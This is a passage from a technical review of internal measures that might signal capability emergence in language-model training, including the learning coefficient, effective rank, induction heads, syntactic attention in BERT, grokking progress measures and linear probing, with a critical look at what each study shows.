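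$$F = \frac{c}{2}\,\overline{u} - \frac{1}{2}\,\overline{\ln u} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2\pi}{c}$$

where the bars are averages over the eigenvalues and c sets the penalty on large weights. The first term rises with the average eigenvalue, while the second rewards a matrix that avoids very small ones. A heavier tail therefore has a cost and a benefit, and there is an optimal amount of it.

To find the optimum, the team describe the spectrum with a distribution whose tail gets heavier as the parameter κ rises or the parameter β falls. In their theory, the ratio κ/β has an optimal value. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the ratio fell during training, and the test error was lowest at that value. In Pythia 1B and 12B, the ratio reached its optimum early and stayed near it, while κ kept rising and the error kept falling.

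This result does not mean that a heavier tail is always better. In the simplest version of the theory, the average eigenvalue is constant at the optimal ratio, so F can fall only if the eigenvalues become more equal. Keeping the ratio constant while κ rises also requires raising β, which makes the tail decay faster. By this account, Pythia improves as its tail gets lighter, which would fit the finding in *Diffract* that the best models are not those with the cleanest power laws.

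During training, F correlated with the loss on LAMBADA at 0.986 in Pythia 1B and 0.965 in Pythia 12B. As with the degree of emergence, any two curves that change quickly and then level off will correlate strongly. LAMBADA loss is also a prediction loss, so the result shows that F tracks the loss but doesn't show that it anticipates a capability. The researchers also set c using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, which a developer doesn't know until the run is over.

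Comparing finished models avoids the shared trend over time. F correlated with LAMBADA accuracy at −0.66 across six Pythia models, and with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba. With only six models, two unrelated rankings would correlate as strongly as in the Pythia case about one time in six. The derivation also assumes regression and a perfect fit to the training data, neither of which holds for language models. The formula failed for vision transformers and for models trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons) before the last layer.

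### The local learning coefficient

The loss surface assigns a loss to every possible setting of the weights. Near a trained solution, some changes to the weights raise the loss, while others don't affect it, such as changes to a weight whose output is unused. The surface is called degenerate if many changes leave the loss the same. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures degeneracy with a learning coefficient λ.

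Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use a local version of it. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

where c is a constant and m is 1 in simple cases. The lower λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks. The table shows this for a model with just two weights.

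| Loss near the minimum | λ | Share of the area left when ε becomes 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1/100 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 3/4 | 1/32 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| w₁² (w₂ unused) | 1/2 | 1/10 |

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of weights, and each unused weight lowers λ by 1/2. Researchers therefore treat λ as a measure of the solution's effective complexity. It doesn't depend on how steeply the loss rises, so 100w² and w² give the same λ. Liu, Xie and colleagues used the trace of the Hessian to distinguish models with equal loss. The trace does vary with steepness, but it is the same whether a weight is unused or raises the loss as w⁴.

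In practice, researchers estimate λ by sampling. From the checkpoint's weights w*, they take a few hundred small steps, each combining the gradient of the loss, random noise and a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda} = k\,\big(\text{average loss during the steps} - L(w^*)\big)$$

where k depends on the sample size and on how strongly the sampler favours low loss over random movement. On a degenerate surface, the sampler can wander without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues set k to about 21.7, so an average rise of 2 in the loss would give an estimate of 43.

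The estimate also depends on the step size and the strength of the pull. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses the same formula with a sampler that adapts the step size for each weight. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints, where the sampler may diverge. The calculation also takes a lot of compute. Covering all the checkpoints of a model with 3 million weights took about 200 GPU-hours.

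### When the more complex solution wins

The learning coefficient matters because of its role in another Bayesian free energy, this time for a region of weight space. With n training examples, the free energy of the region around a solution is approximately

$$F = nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where L is the solution's loss. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every setting of the weights according to how well it explains the data, and nearly all of the probability ends up in the region with the lowest F. If two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one wins, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection.

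Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one, but a learning coefficient 10 higher. Its lower loss gives it an advantage of 0.001n, and its higher learning coefficient adds a penalty of 10 ln n.

| Examples n | Advantage from lower loss | Cost of complexity | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Simple |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | Simple |
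| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | Roughly equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | Complex |

The change is abrupt because the relative probability of the two regions is e raised to the difference in F. The complex solution's probability rises from 10% to 90% over only about 4,800 examples near the crossover. Each solution's loss and complexity stay the same, and only their relative probability changes, as in a first-order transition.

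The crossover point is approximate because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If these terms added 5 to the free energy of the complex solution, the crossover would come about 5,500 examples later.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs to predict text from the Pile, and estimated λ throughout training. They smoothed the λ curve and used its plateaus, where λ briefly stopped changing, to divide training into five stages. They then examined what the model had learned in each stage.

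| Stage | Steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | It learned which tokens tend to follow the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and started to use word position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the preceding token, while λ fell |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions improved later in the text |
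| 5 | After 17,000 | The team found no major change |

The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds, although the fifth split into more stages in three of them. λ helps to date stage boundaries that are not obvious in this model's loss curve, and it requires no prior knowledge of the circuits involved. However, the positions of the boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the use of a logarithmic time axis.

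A second model, with about 50,000 weights, gives better evidence that λ contains information missing from the loss. It learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, λ fell sharply while predictions on typical prompts kept improving. Over the same period, the model got worse on prompts with unusually large numbers, and many of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. The training loss alone would have suggested steady progress. λ revealed four boundaries between stages of training, and the Hessian showed only one of them.

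Neither experiment establishes a lead time. The researchers describe the changes in λ and in the models as coinciding, and one can recognise a plateau only after the curve has left it. Even then, a plateau doesn't show which capability comes next. There was one early sign of the induction heads. The heads that later made up the circuit began to connect in stage 2, before any measurable change in their attention or the model's output. But the researchers detected this by examining the weights of those particular heads, which they had identified from the finished circuit.

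A single λ for the whole model probably reflects only large changes. Hoogland and colleagues point to later work that estimates a refined coefficient for individual parts of a network, such as attention heads, and for different kinds of text. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) extends the comparison to all 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B, for the task of predicting the next closing bracket. It identifies a five-stage circuit by intervening on the model, then compares the circuit with the measured local geometry of every component. Because it finds the circuit without using the geometry, any agreement between them would not be circular.

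### Sample size and training time

In the free-energy formula, n is the number of examples available to a Bayesian learner that considers every possible setting of the weights. It is not the number of training steps. Pythia has seen 117,000 sequences by step 115, but a solution with a crossover at n = 117,000 would not necessarily appear then. Halving the learning rate would delay most of what the network learns without changing n at any step.

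Gradient descent also follows a single path. A Bayesian learner moves to a better region as soon as that region has the lowest free energy, however far away it is, but a network has to reach it through a series of small updates, so it may stay in a worse region for a long time.

λ is also hard to measure during training, because it is defined only at a minimum of the loss and a mid-training checkpoint is not at one. One would expect the sampler to drift towards lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when the pull back towards the checkpoint was strong enough, but they consider why this works an open problem.

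The stages in which λ fell are also hard to reconcile with the worked example, in which a model always gains accuracy by becoming more complex. The theory allows λ to drop at constant loss, since that would also lower the free energy, but it doesn't predict when such a drop should happen. The best evidence for a link between the theory and ordinary training comes from small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input. Earlier researchers found that both Bayesian inference and gradient descent on these networks switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and that the estimated λ jumped at these switches.

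### Effective rank and the three phases of pretraining

The geometry of a model's hidden states is cheaper to measure. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran 15,000 passages of web text through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final token. These vectors form a cloud in a space with, for example, 2,048 dimensions. If pᵢ is the share of the cloud's variance along its ith principal direction, the effective rank, or RankMe, is

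$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

RankMe is 4 when four directions each have 25% of the variance. It is 2.6 when one direction has 70% and the others 10% each, and 1.2 when one has 97% and the others 1% each. The team also measured how quickly the variance declines from one direction to the next, and got similar results.

While the loss fell almost steadily, RankMe went through three phases, which Li and colleagues call warmup, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking. During warmup, it collapsed while the learning rate was still rising to its maximum, and early OLMo 2 checkpoints produced repetitive text unrelated to the prompt. RankMe then rose to two or three times its low point in the entropy-seeking phase, and declined again in the compression-seeking phase as the variance became concentrated in fewer directions. They found these phases in Pythia models from 160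 million to 12 billion weights and in two sizes of OLMo 2, although RankMe seems to have risen and fallen again later in the much longer run of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2.

To link the phases to behaviour, the team compared Pythia's predictions with those of an "∞-gram" model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the training data and predicts whatever followed it there. On TriviaQA questions, 89% of these stretches were five tokens or shorter, so the comparison mostly measures memory for short phrases. In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights, agreement with the ∞-gram model rose during the expansion phase, peaked near its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ improved in both phases, while most of the gain on TriviaQA came during the compression phase.

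This finding is more specific than a correlation between two rising curves, because the turning point in RankMe comes at about the same time as a change in what the model is learning. But Li and colleagues do not report that RankMe turns first, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational. They also do not test whether RankMe predicts TriviaQA scores better than the loss does. In Du and colleagues' models, TriviaQA scores followed the loss so closely that another measure could explain little more. The rise that looks sudden in Pythia may look gradual when plotted against loss.

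A RankMe value is also ambiguous, because a model can reach it once as RankMe rises and again as it falls, with very different capabilities. Across Pythia checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe (−0.64 to −0.89, depending on the model), even though both rose during the expansion phase. The sign of the overall correlation therefore depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Post-training doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since fine-tuning on example answers raised RankMe and reinforcement learning lowered it.

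### What the dominant directions contribute

Li and colleagues removed some directions from a model's hidden states to test which ones it needs. The table shows the effect on SciQ, where guessing scores 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | With only the top 10 | With only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
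| OLMo 2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

The researchers take this result as a reason to use measures such as RankMe that cover the whole spectrum. The result also makes the compression phase harder to interpret. The directions with the most variance contributed almost nothing to SciQ accuracy, so the growing concentration of variance in them probably isn't what improves the score. The useful information seems to be in the many directions with little variance, each of which has only a small influence on RankMe.

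The phases may be a general consequence of how models learn to predict tokens. Li and colleagues reproduced them in a small linear model that classifies inputs. The frequent classes separated first, then the hidden states spread out as predictions for those classes became more confident. The rare classes separated last, and because the model had fewer dimensions than classes, they shared the directions that were already dominant. The compression phase disappeared when all classes were equally common or when there were nearly as many dimensions as classes.

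Language models meet both conditions for compression, because a few tokens are very common and the vocabulary is far larger than the hidden state. But the linear model goes through all three phases without learning to use context or answer questions, so passing from one phase to the next is not by itself evidence that a model has gained such a capability.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) describes these changes in a physical framework, using 19 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B and treating training as the control parameter. The difficulty here is again that a network at a given step has not settled into a state determined by that step.

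### A claimed lead of 49,000 steps

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* makes the clearest claim that geometry changes before a capability appears. It computed RankMe on the prompts of particular tasks in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights. RankMe fell by 50 to 90% within the first 32 to 256 steps and then partly recovered. On logical deduction, a task that requires working out the order of several objects from a list of clues, the largest model scored 0% until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Since RankMe had fallen and partly recovered by step 1,000, the paper reports that the geometric change preceded the capability by roughly 49,000 steps, or about 103 billion tokens.

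That figure seems to be the distance from step 1,000 to step 50,000, when the model was already solving a quarter of the problems. A lower threshold for the onset would shorten the lead. The cause of the lead matters more than its length. RankMe also collapsed and recovered at the start of training on other tasks, so the later a capability appears, the longer the lead.

The 410-million-weight model shows why this would make a poor warning. On the same prompts, its RankMe also collapsed at step 32, to 6.8 compared with 7.8 in the larger model, and then recovered. Its accuracy on logical deduction reached 28% at step 100,000 but later fell to 4%, while the larger model, whose early geometry was nearly the same, kept improving. Ordering the benchmarks by RankMe also gave the same order in the two smaller models and almost the same order in the largest, which suggests that RankMe depends more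 on the prompts than on whether the model will learn the task.

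## Circuits that form abruptly during training

RankMe and the learning coefficient describe a whole model, so a change in either one does not show which capability is involved. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying a single circuit, a small group of components that together carry out one computation. If they know what the circuit computes, they know which capability to expect from it. They can also test whether the capability depends on the circuit by removing the circuit or stopping it from forming.

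### How an induction head works

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how an induction head works with another attention head in an earlier layer to continue a sequence that has occurred before. For example, after the text "seven lamp river seven", the pair makes the model more likely to predict "lamp".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
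| Token | seven | lamp | river | seven |
| Added by the earlier head | | came after "seven" | came after "lamp" | came after "river" |

The earlier head, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the next position. At position 4, the induction head compares the current token, "seven", with the copied information at every earlier position. The match is at position 2, so the head attends there and raises the probability of "lamp". This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text.

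A one-layer model can't do this. Its heads can compare "seven" only with the tokens themselves, so a head could find the first "seven" but not the position after it.

Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in large models using repeated sequences of random tokens, on which memorised phrases are no help. A head's prefix-matching score measures how much of its attention goes to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored well and also made the copied token more likely.

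### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues tracked these scores in 34 transformers, each trained once. They compared the scores with in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more preceding text. They measured this as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed level. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as high a probability at position 500 as at position 50.

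Prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Individual predictions changed as they would if induction heads had formed. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model got much better at completing "The Dursleys" where the name had appeared earlier in the text. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

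These changes were simultaneous to within the spacing of the checkpoints. The small models, with one to six layers, had a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, so if one change had come several hundred million tokens before another, the gap should have been visible. The larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion weights, had checkpoints only at powers of two. Most of them had no checkpoint between 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so the order of changes within that interval is unknown.

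The prefix-matching score probably couldn't give much warning even with more checkpoints, because it measures the copying behaviour itself. The connection between the two heads is a better candidate for an early signal, because Hoogland and colleagues detected it in the weights of their small transformer before the output changed.

Simultaneous changes could also have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change in the training settings fell within the window, and found the same pattern in small models trained only on books. They then changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In the modified models, the key vector k at each position, which a head compares with the query from the current position, could include part of the key before it:

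$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. A single head can now find the position after "seven" without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The change could also help other circuits that use the preceding token, so it doesn't isolate induction heads completely.

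The researchers also removed heads one at a time from the small models. In models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training. They did not repeat the experiment in the larger models, partly because of the cost. The table gives their ratings of the evidence.

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
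|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

According to "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", the most plausible alternative explanation for in-context learning in large models is that other circuits combining heads from different layers form at the same time as induction heads and produce much of it. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also do more than copy. One attends to the matching word in another language when the model translates, although it still meets the definition of an induction head on random tokens. A high prefix-matching score therefore doesn't fully describe what a head does on ordinary text.

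The in-context learning score is limited too, because it can't distinguish a capable model from a weak one. It was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-weight model, since large models gain most of their advantage within the first few tokens. Researchers can still use it to date a change that nearly all transformers go through.

### Syntactic attention comes before grammar in BERT

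BERT, which learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, is a clearer case of an internal change that comes first. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to its adjective and another to its verb. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) they test whether BERT needs it to learn grammar.

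Their internal measure is the attachment score. For each word, they find the other word with which it exchanges the most attention in a given head. They then choose the best head for each type of grammatical relation and calculate how often these choices match a standard grammatical analysis. To measure grammatical ability, they use BLiMP, which contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. For example, BERT is correct if it assigns a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to "These patients do respect himself", so guessing scores 50%.

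They define the onset of each measure f as the point where its curve accelerates most:

$$t_{\text{onset}} = \arg\max_t \Big( \big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big] \Big)$$

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. Both measures also visibly jumped, and they still did when the researchers replaced the accuracy scores with continuous ones.

In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Each step used 256 sequences of 512 tokens, so the drop began at about 2.6 billion tokens and ended at about 3.9 billion. The attachment score rose sharply at the beginning of the drop and then levelled off. The onset for BLiMP came during the second part of the drop, so it followed the rise in attachment score by at most about 10,000 steps, or 1.3 billion tokens.

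The attachment score did rise before the model's grammar improved, but a developer could have had equally early warning from the loss, which began to drop as the score rose. The model's performance after fine-tuning on other language tasks also improved at that point. The attachment score adds an explanation for the drop, from which a developer would know to expect better grammar in particular.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

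Chen and colleagues then trained models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head, added over both directions. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, each averaged over three runs.

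| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the attachment score nor BLiMP accuracy had a clear onset, and the final accuracy was lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but this is too strong as a general claim. The penalised models still scored well above 50%, and the researchers say that models eventually learn other ways to represent some of this grammar.

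The rewarded models are evidence that the penalty did not lower the BLiMP score simply by making training worse. They had much higher loss than the penalised models but better grammar. Ranking the two groups by syntactic attention would therefore have put their grammatical ability in the right order, while ranking them by loss would have reversed it. However, the researchers had to alter the training objective to separate loss from capability, as Liu, Xie and colleagues did with their adversarial models.

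Strengthening the structure beyond its usual level did not improve grammar, and attachment score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy across 25 ordinary BERT runs with different random seeds. Both results make sense if a model needs a minimum amount of syntactic attention and gains nothing from more. In the rewarded models, the BLiMP onset came before the attachment score had levelled off, which also suggests a minimum. The attachment score may therefore help predict when grammatical ability will appear in a run, even though it doesn't predict which finished model will be better at grammar.

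By penalising syntactic attention for different lengths of time, the researchers could make it appear earlier or later. The BLiMP onset still came after it, which is the best evidence that the order is not a coincidence.

These experiments also showed that syntactic attention competes with another way of predicting words. Under the penalty, the loss had a separate early drop at around step 6,000, when the models seem to have started using more distant words. Penalising syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps made it form sooner and more strongly afterwards, although the benefit was no longer statistically significant after 300,000 steps. If the penalty lasted well beyond step 6,000, the usual jump in the attachment score did not occur. Removing the penalty in the middle of the early drop produced the worst models.

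### Hidden progress before grokking

The longest lead comes from a much simpler task, addition modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Each epoch was one pass through the training sums, made in a single training step. The model grokked at around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues studied how one network changed over time, while Rubin and colleagues' theory of grokking concerns the state a network settles into.

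They began with the finished model and worked out how it adds. It represents each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers becomes adding two rotations. For each possible answer c, it then computes a score of roughly

$$\sum_k a_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a + b - c)\right)$$

where the weights aₖ are fixed and k takes only five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer.

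A single frequency would leave some wrong answers almost tied with the right one. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a circle add up to almost a full turn. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong answer scores only 1.4.

As a check, the researchers removed each of the five frequencies from the model's output, and the loss rose substantially every time. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%.

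They then used the five frequencies to define two progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only these frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the adding circuit improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing them, and it rises as the model comes to depend on the circuit instead of memorised answers.

| Epochs | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
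|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Low | High | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The progress measures were already changing about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped. The circuit had formed by the time of the drop, but the memorised answers were presumably still interfering on new sums. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, then favoured the circuit over the memorised answers because the circuit solved the task with smaller weights. The accuracy jumped as the memorised part disappeared.

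### Why the measures needed the finished circuit

Computing the restricted loss at epoch 1,400 requires knowing which five of the 56 distinct frequencies the model will end up using, and there are about 3.8 million possible sets. It also requires knowing that the model will use rotations to add. Nanda and colleagues learned both facts from the finished model and then applied the measures to earlier checkpoints.

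Two of their other statistics required less knowledge of the circuit but would have given a poorer warning. The first measures how strongly the weights are concentrated in a few frequencies, whichever those are. It rose sharply only during cleanup, along with test accuracy. The second, the sum of squared weights, requires no knowledge of the circuit and started to fall early, but weights can shrink for many reasons, so the fall isn't evidence that the model is learning to add.

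Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use even the restricted loss to predict when grokking will happen, because they have no theory of how far it must fall first. They also note that their measures apply to one task in small networks and took a lot of manual work to find.

The long delay between a circuit starting to form and test accuracy rising may not occur in pretraining either. The model was trained on the same 3,831 sums thousands of times, whereas a Pythia model is trained on most of its text only once or twice. When Nanda and colleagues trained on a larger share of the sums, training and test loss fell sharply together, with no gap between them. Without a long period of memorisation, test accuracy may not stay flat while a circuit forms.

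There is some evidence that circuits for recalling facts also form before performance improves. Barez and colleagues report that Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found these circuits forming while performance was flat, just before it improved rapidly. As in BERT, the researchers recognised the precursor after performance had improved.

### Circuits in larger models and longer runs

If induction heads form in Pythia after as many tokens as in Olsson and colleagues' models, some capabilities start to improve before the heads appear. SciQ scores, for example, had already risen by step 1,000, although the rest of the early gain might depend on induction heads.

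Barez and colleagues report that Tigges and colleagues (2024) found, in Pythia's circuits, that an algorithm can persist while the components that implement it change. A measure that tracks particular heads could therefore fall even though the model was as capable as before. To avoid this, researchers would have to search for the algorithm again at each checkpoint.

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, ran this kind of search on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They tested 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, at 40 checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 200,000 and in the final model. For each predicted token, they traced backwards through the network and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. The number of attention heads involved in the facts rose over training from 113 to 423, out of 1,024.

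The model first reached 80% accuracy at step 25,000 when the answer was a place or another non-personal category, and at step 70,000 when it was a person's name. Hakimi and colleagues describe the number of active heads as rising steadily throughout training, so that number doesn't indicate when the model reached 80% on either type of answer. Their first checkpoint after initialization is at 20 billion tokens, too late to show how the earliest circuits formed.

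The heads that contributed only to particular answers changed the most, while those that contributed to text more generally were much more stable. Between step 200,000 and the final model, the overlap for the answer-specific heads was 0.2, so only a fifth of the heads in either set were in both. Hakimi and colleagues interpret this as frequent reassignment, but the heads could also have changed slowly, since almost 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two checkpoints.

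Other work suggests that circuits can build on one another. Barez and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that some induction heads turn into function-vector heads, which come to contribute most to a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Prefix-matching scores could therefore fall while this ability improves.

Circuits can also combine to produce a jump that none of them shows individually. In controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024), also described by Barez and colleagues, many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions largely added up, producing a sharp transition in the model's behaviour. A search for a single component that changed abruptly would have failed, even among the right heads.

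Competition can remove a capability. In earlier experiments on synthetic data, small transformers learned to use examples in the prompt (in-context learning), but as the training loss kept falling, they came to rely on answers stored in their weights instead. It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary pretraining, where new text keeps in-context learning useful.

### The price of a causal test

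Circuit measures provide stronger evidence than other internal measures that a change in the network contributes to a capability, because researchers can intervene on the circuit. But intervening during training requires new training runs. Chen and colleagues trained three models for each setting and had to label the grammatical structure of Wikipedia before applying the penalty. Repeating this for one capability of a large language model would require several full pretraining runs.

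Removing heads from existing checkpoints takes less computation, but Olsson and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to test every head grows as N^1.33, where N is the number of weights. A model 1,000 times as large would therefore need about 10,000 times as much computation per checkpoint. They ran more than 50,000 such tests on their small models alone.

Monitoring a known circuit takes much less work than discovering what to measure. The prefix-matching score requires only a few repeated random sequences, and the attachment score requires a set of sentences whose grammar is already labelled. Researchers have to make that discovery separately for each mechanism, and they have no finished circuit to study for a capability that no model has yet shown.

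One way to reduce this effort is to look for changes in individual heads without deciding in advance what they should do. Barez and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who estimated a learning coefficient for each head of a two-layer transformer throughout training. Heads with similar functions had similar curves, and Wang and colleagues used the estimates to find a previously unknown circuit that memorises common combinations of tokens. The estimates require a lot of computation, and researchers have tried the method only on very small models. They would still have to study a newly found group of heads to learn which capability it supports.

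Researchers could already use known circuits to forecast when a capability will emerge. For example, they could use some BERT runs to choose an attachment score at which to expect the grammar onset, then predict that onset in new runs before measuring BLiMP. They could also predict the onset from the drop in the loss, to test whether the attachment score gives more accurate timing. Barez and colleagues write that nearly all the existing evidence is retrospective, meaning that researchers identified the precursor only after training had finished.

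## What probes find at successive checkpoints

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from a model's hidden states. It needs only labelled examples, whereas researchers must work out a circuit before they can use a circuit measure. If a probe succeeds at a checkpoint where the model still fails the matching test, the information was present before the capability.

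Researchers can confuse three events when they probe a model. Information becomes decodable when a classifier can extract it from the hidden states. The model uses the information when editing that part of the hidden state changes the output in the expected way. The model shows the capability when it answers a prompt correctly. The first event can occur without the third. In He and colleagues' example, "The keys to the cabinet", the right verb was decodable at a checkpoint where the model still preferred the wrong one. A probe shows only when information becomes decodable, so researchers need an intervention to test whether the model uses it and a behavioural test to date the capability.

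### How a linear probe works

Researchers freeze a checkpoint, run labelled sentences through it and record the hidden states at one layer. They can average these over the tokens of a sentence to get a single vector h. The probe then estimates the probability that the sentence has the property as

$$p(\text{property} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts only w and b, and the probe's accuracy is then measured on sentences it was not trained on. When the two labels are equally common, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

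Accuracy on the training sentences would mean very little. Each hidden state of OLMo 2 1B has 2,048 numbers, so a probe on it has 2,049 adjustable values. With only 320 training sentences, the probe can fit almost any set of labels, even a random one.

A probe can score well on held-out sentences even when the model has learned nothing about the property being tested. An untrained network gives different words different hidden states, so the probe can memorise which words have which label. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. For parts of speech, they give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control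 has a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its success could be memorisation. One that scores 90% and 60% is better evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Researchers studying training should repeat the control at each checkpoint, because memorising may get easier as the hidden states change.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's description-length probing, from 2020, measures how much data the probe needs. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The first block costs one bit per label if there are two labels. Both sides then train a probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on. For K possible labels, the total is

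$$\text{length} = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1)$$

where n₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on the first i blocks. The table gives made-up costs in bits for 320 labels.

| Labels in the block | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 20 | 20 | 36 | 56 | 80 | 212 |
| Late checkpoint | 20 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 172 |

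Both probes end up equally good, at half a bit per label in the last block. The shorter total code length at the late checkpoint shows that the property was easier to extract there, a difference that final accuracy could miss.

*Probing Across Time* (2021) probed successive pretraining checkpoints of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. It found that the model learned linguistic knowledge early, took longer to learn facts and common sense, and did not stably acquire reasoning ability.

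### Four properties in the first 36,000 steps

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed the rerun of OLMo 2 1B's early training. The rerun has 37 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, and the model has trained on about 76 billion tokens by step 36,000.

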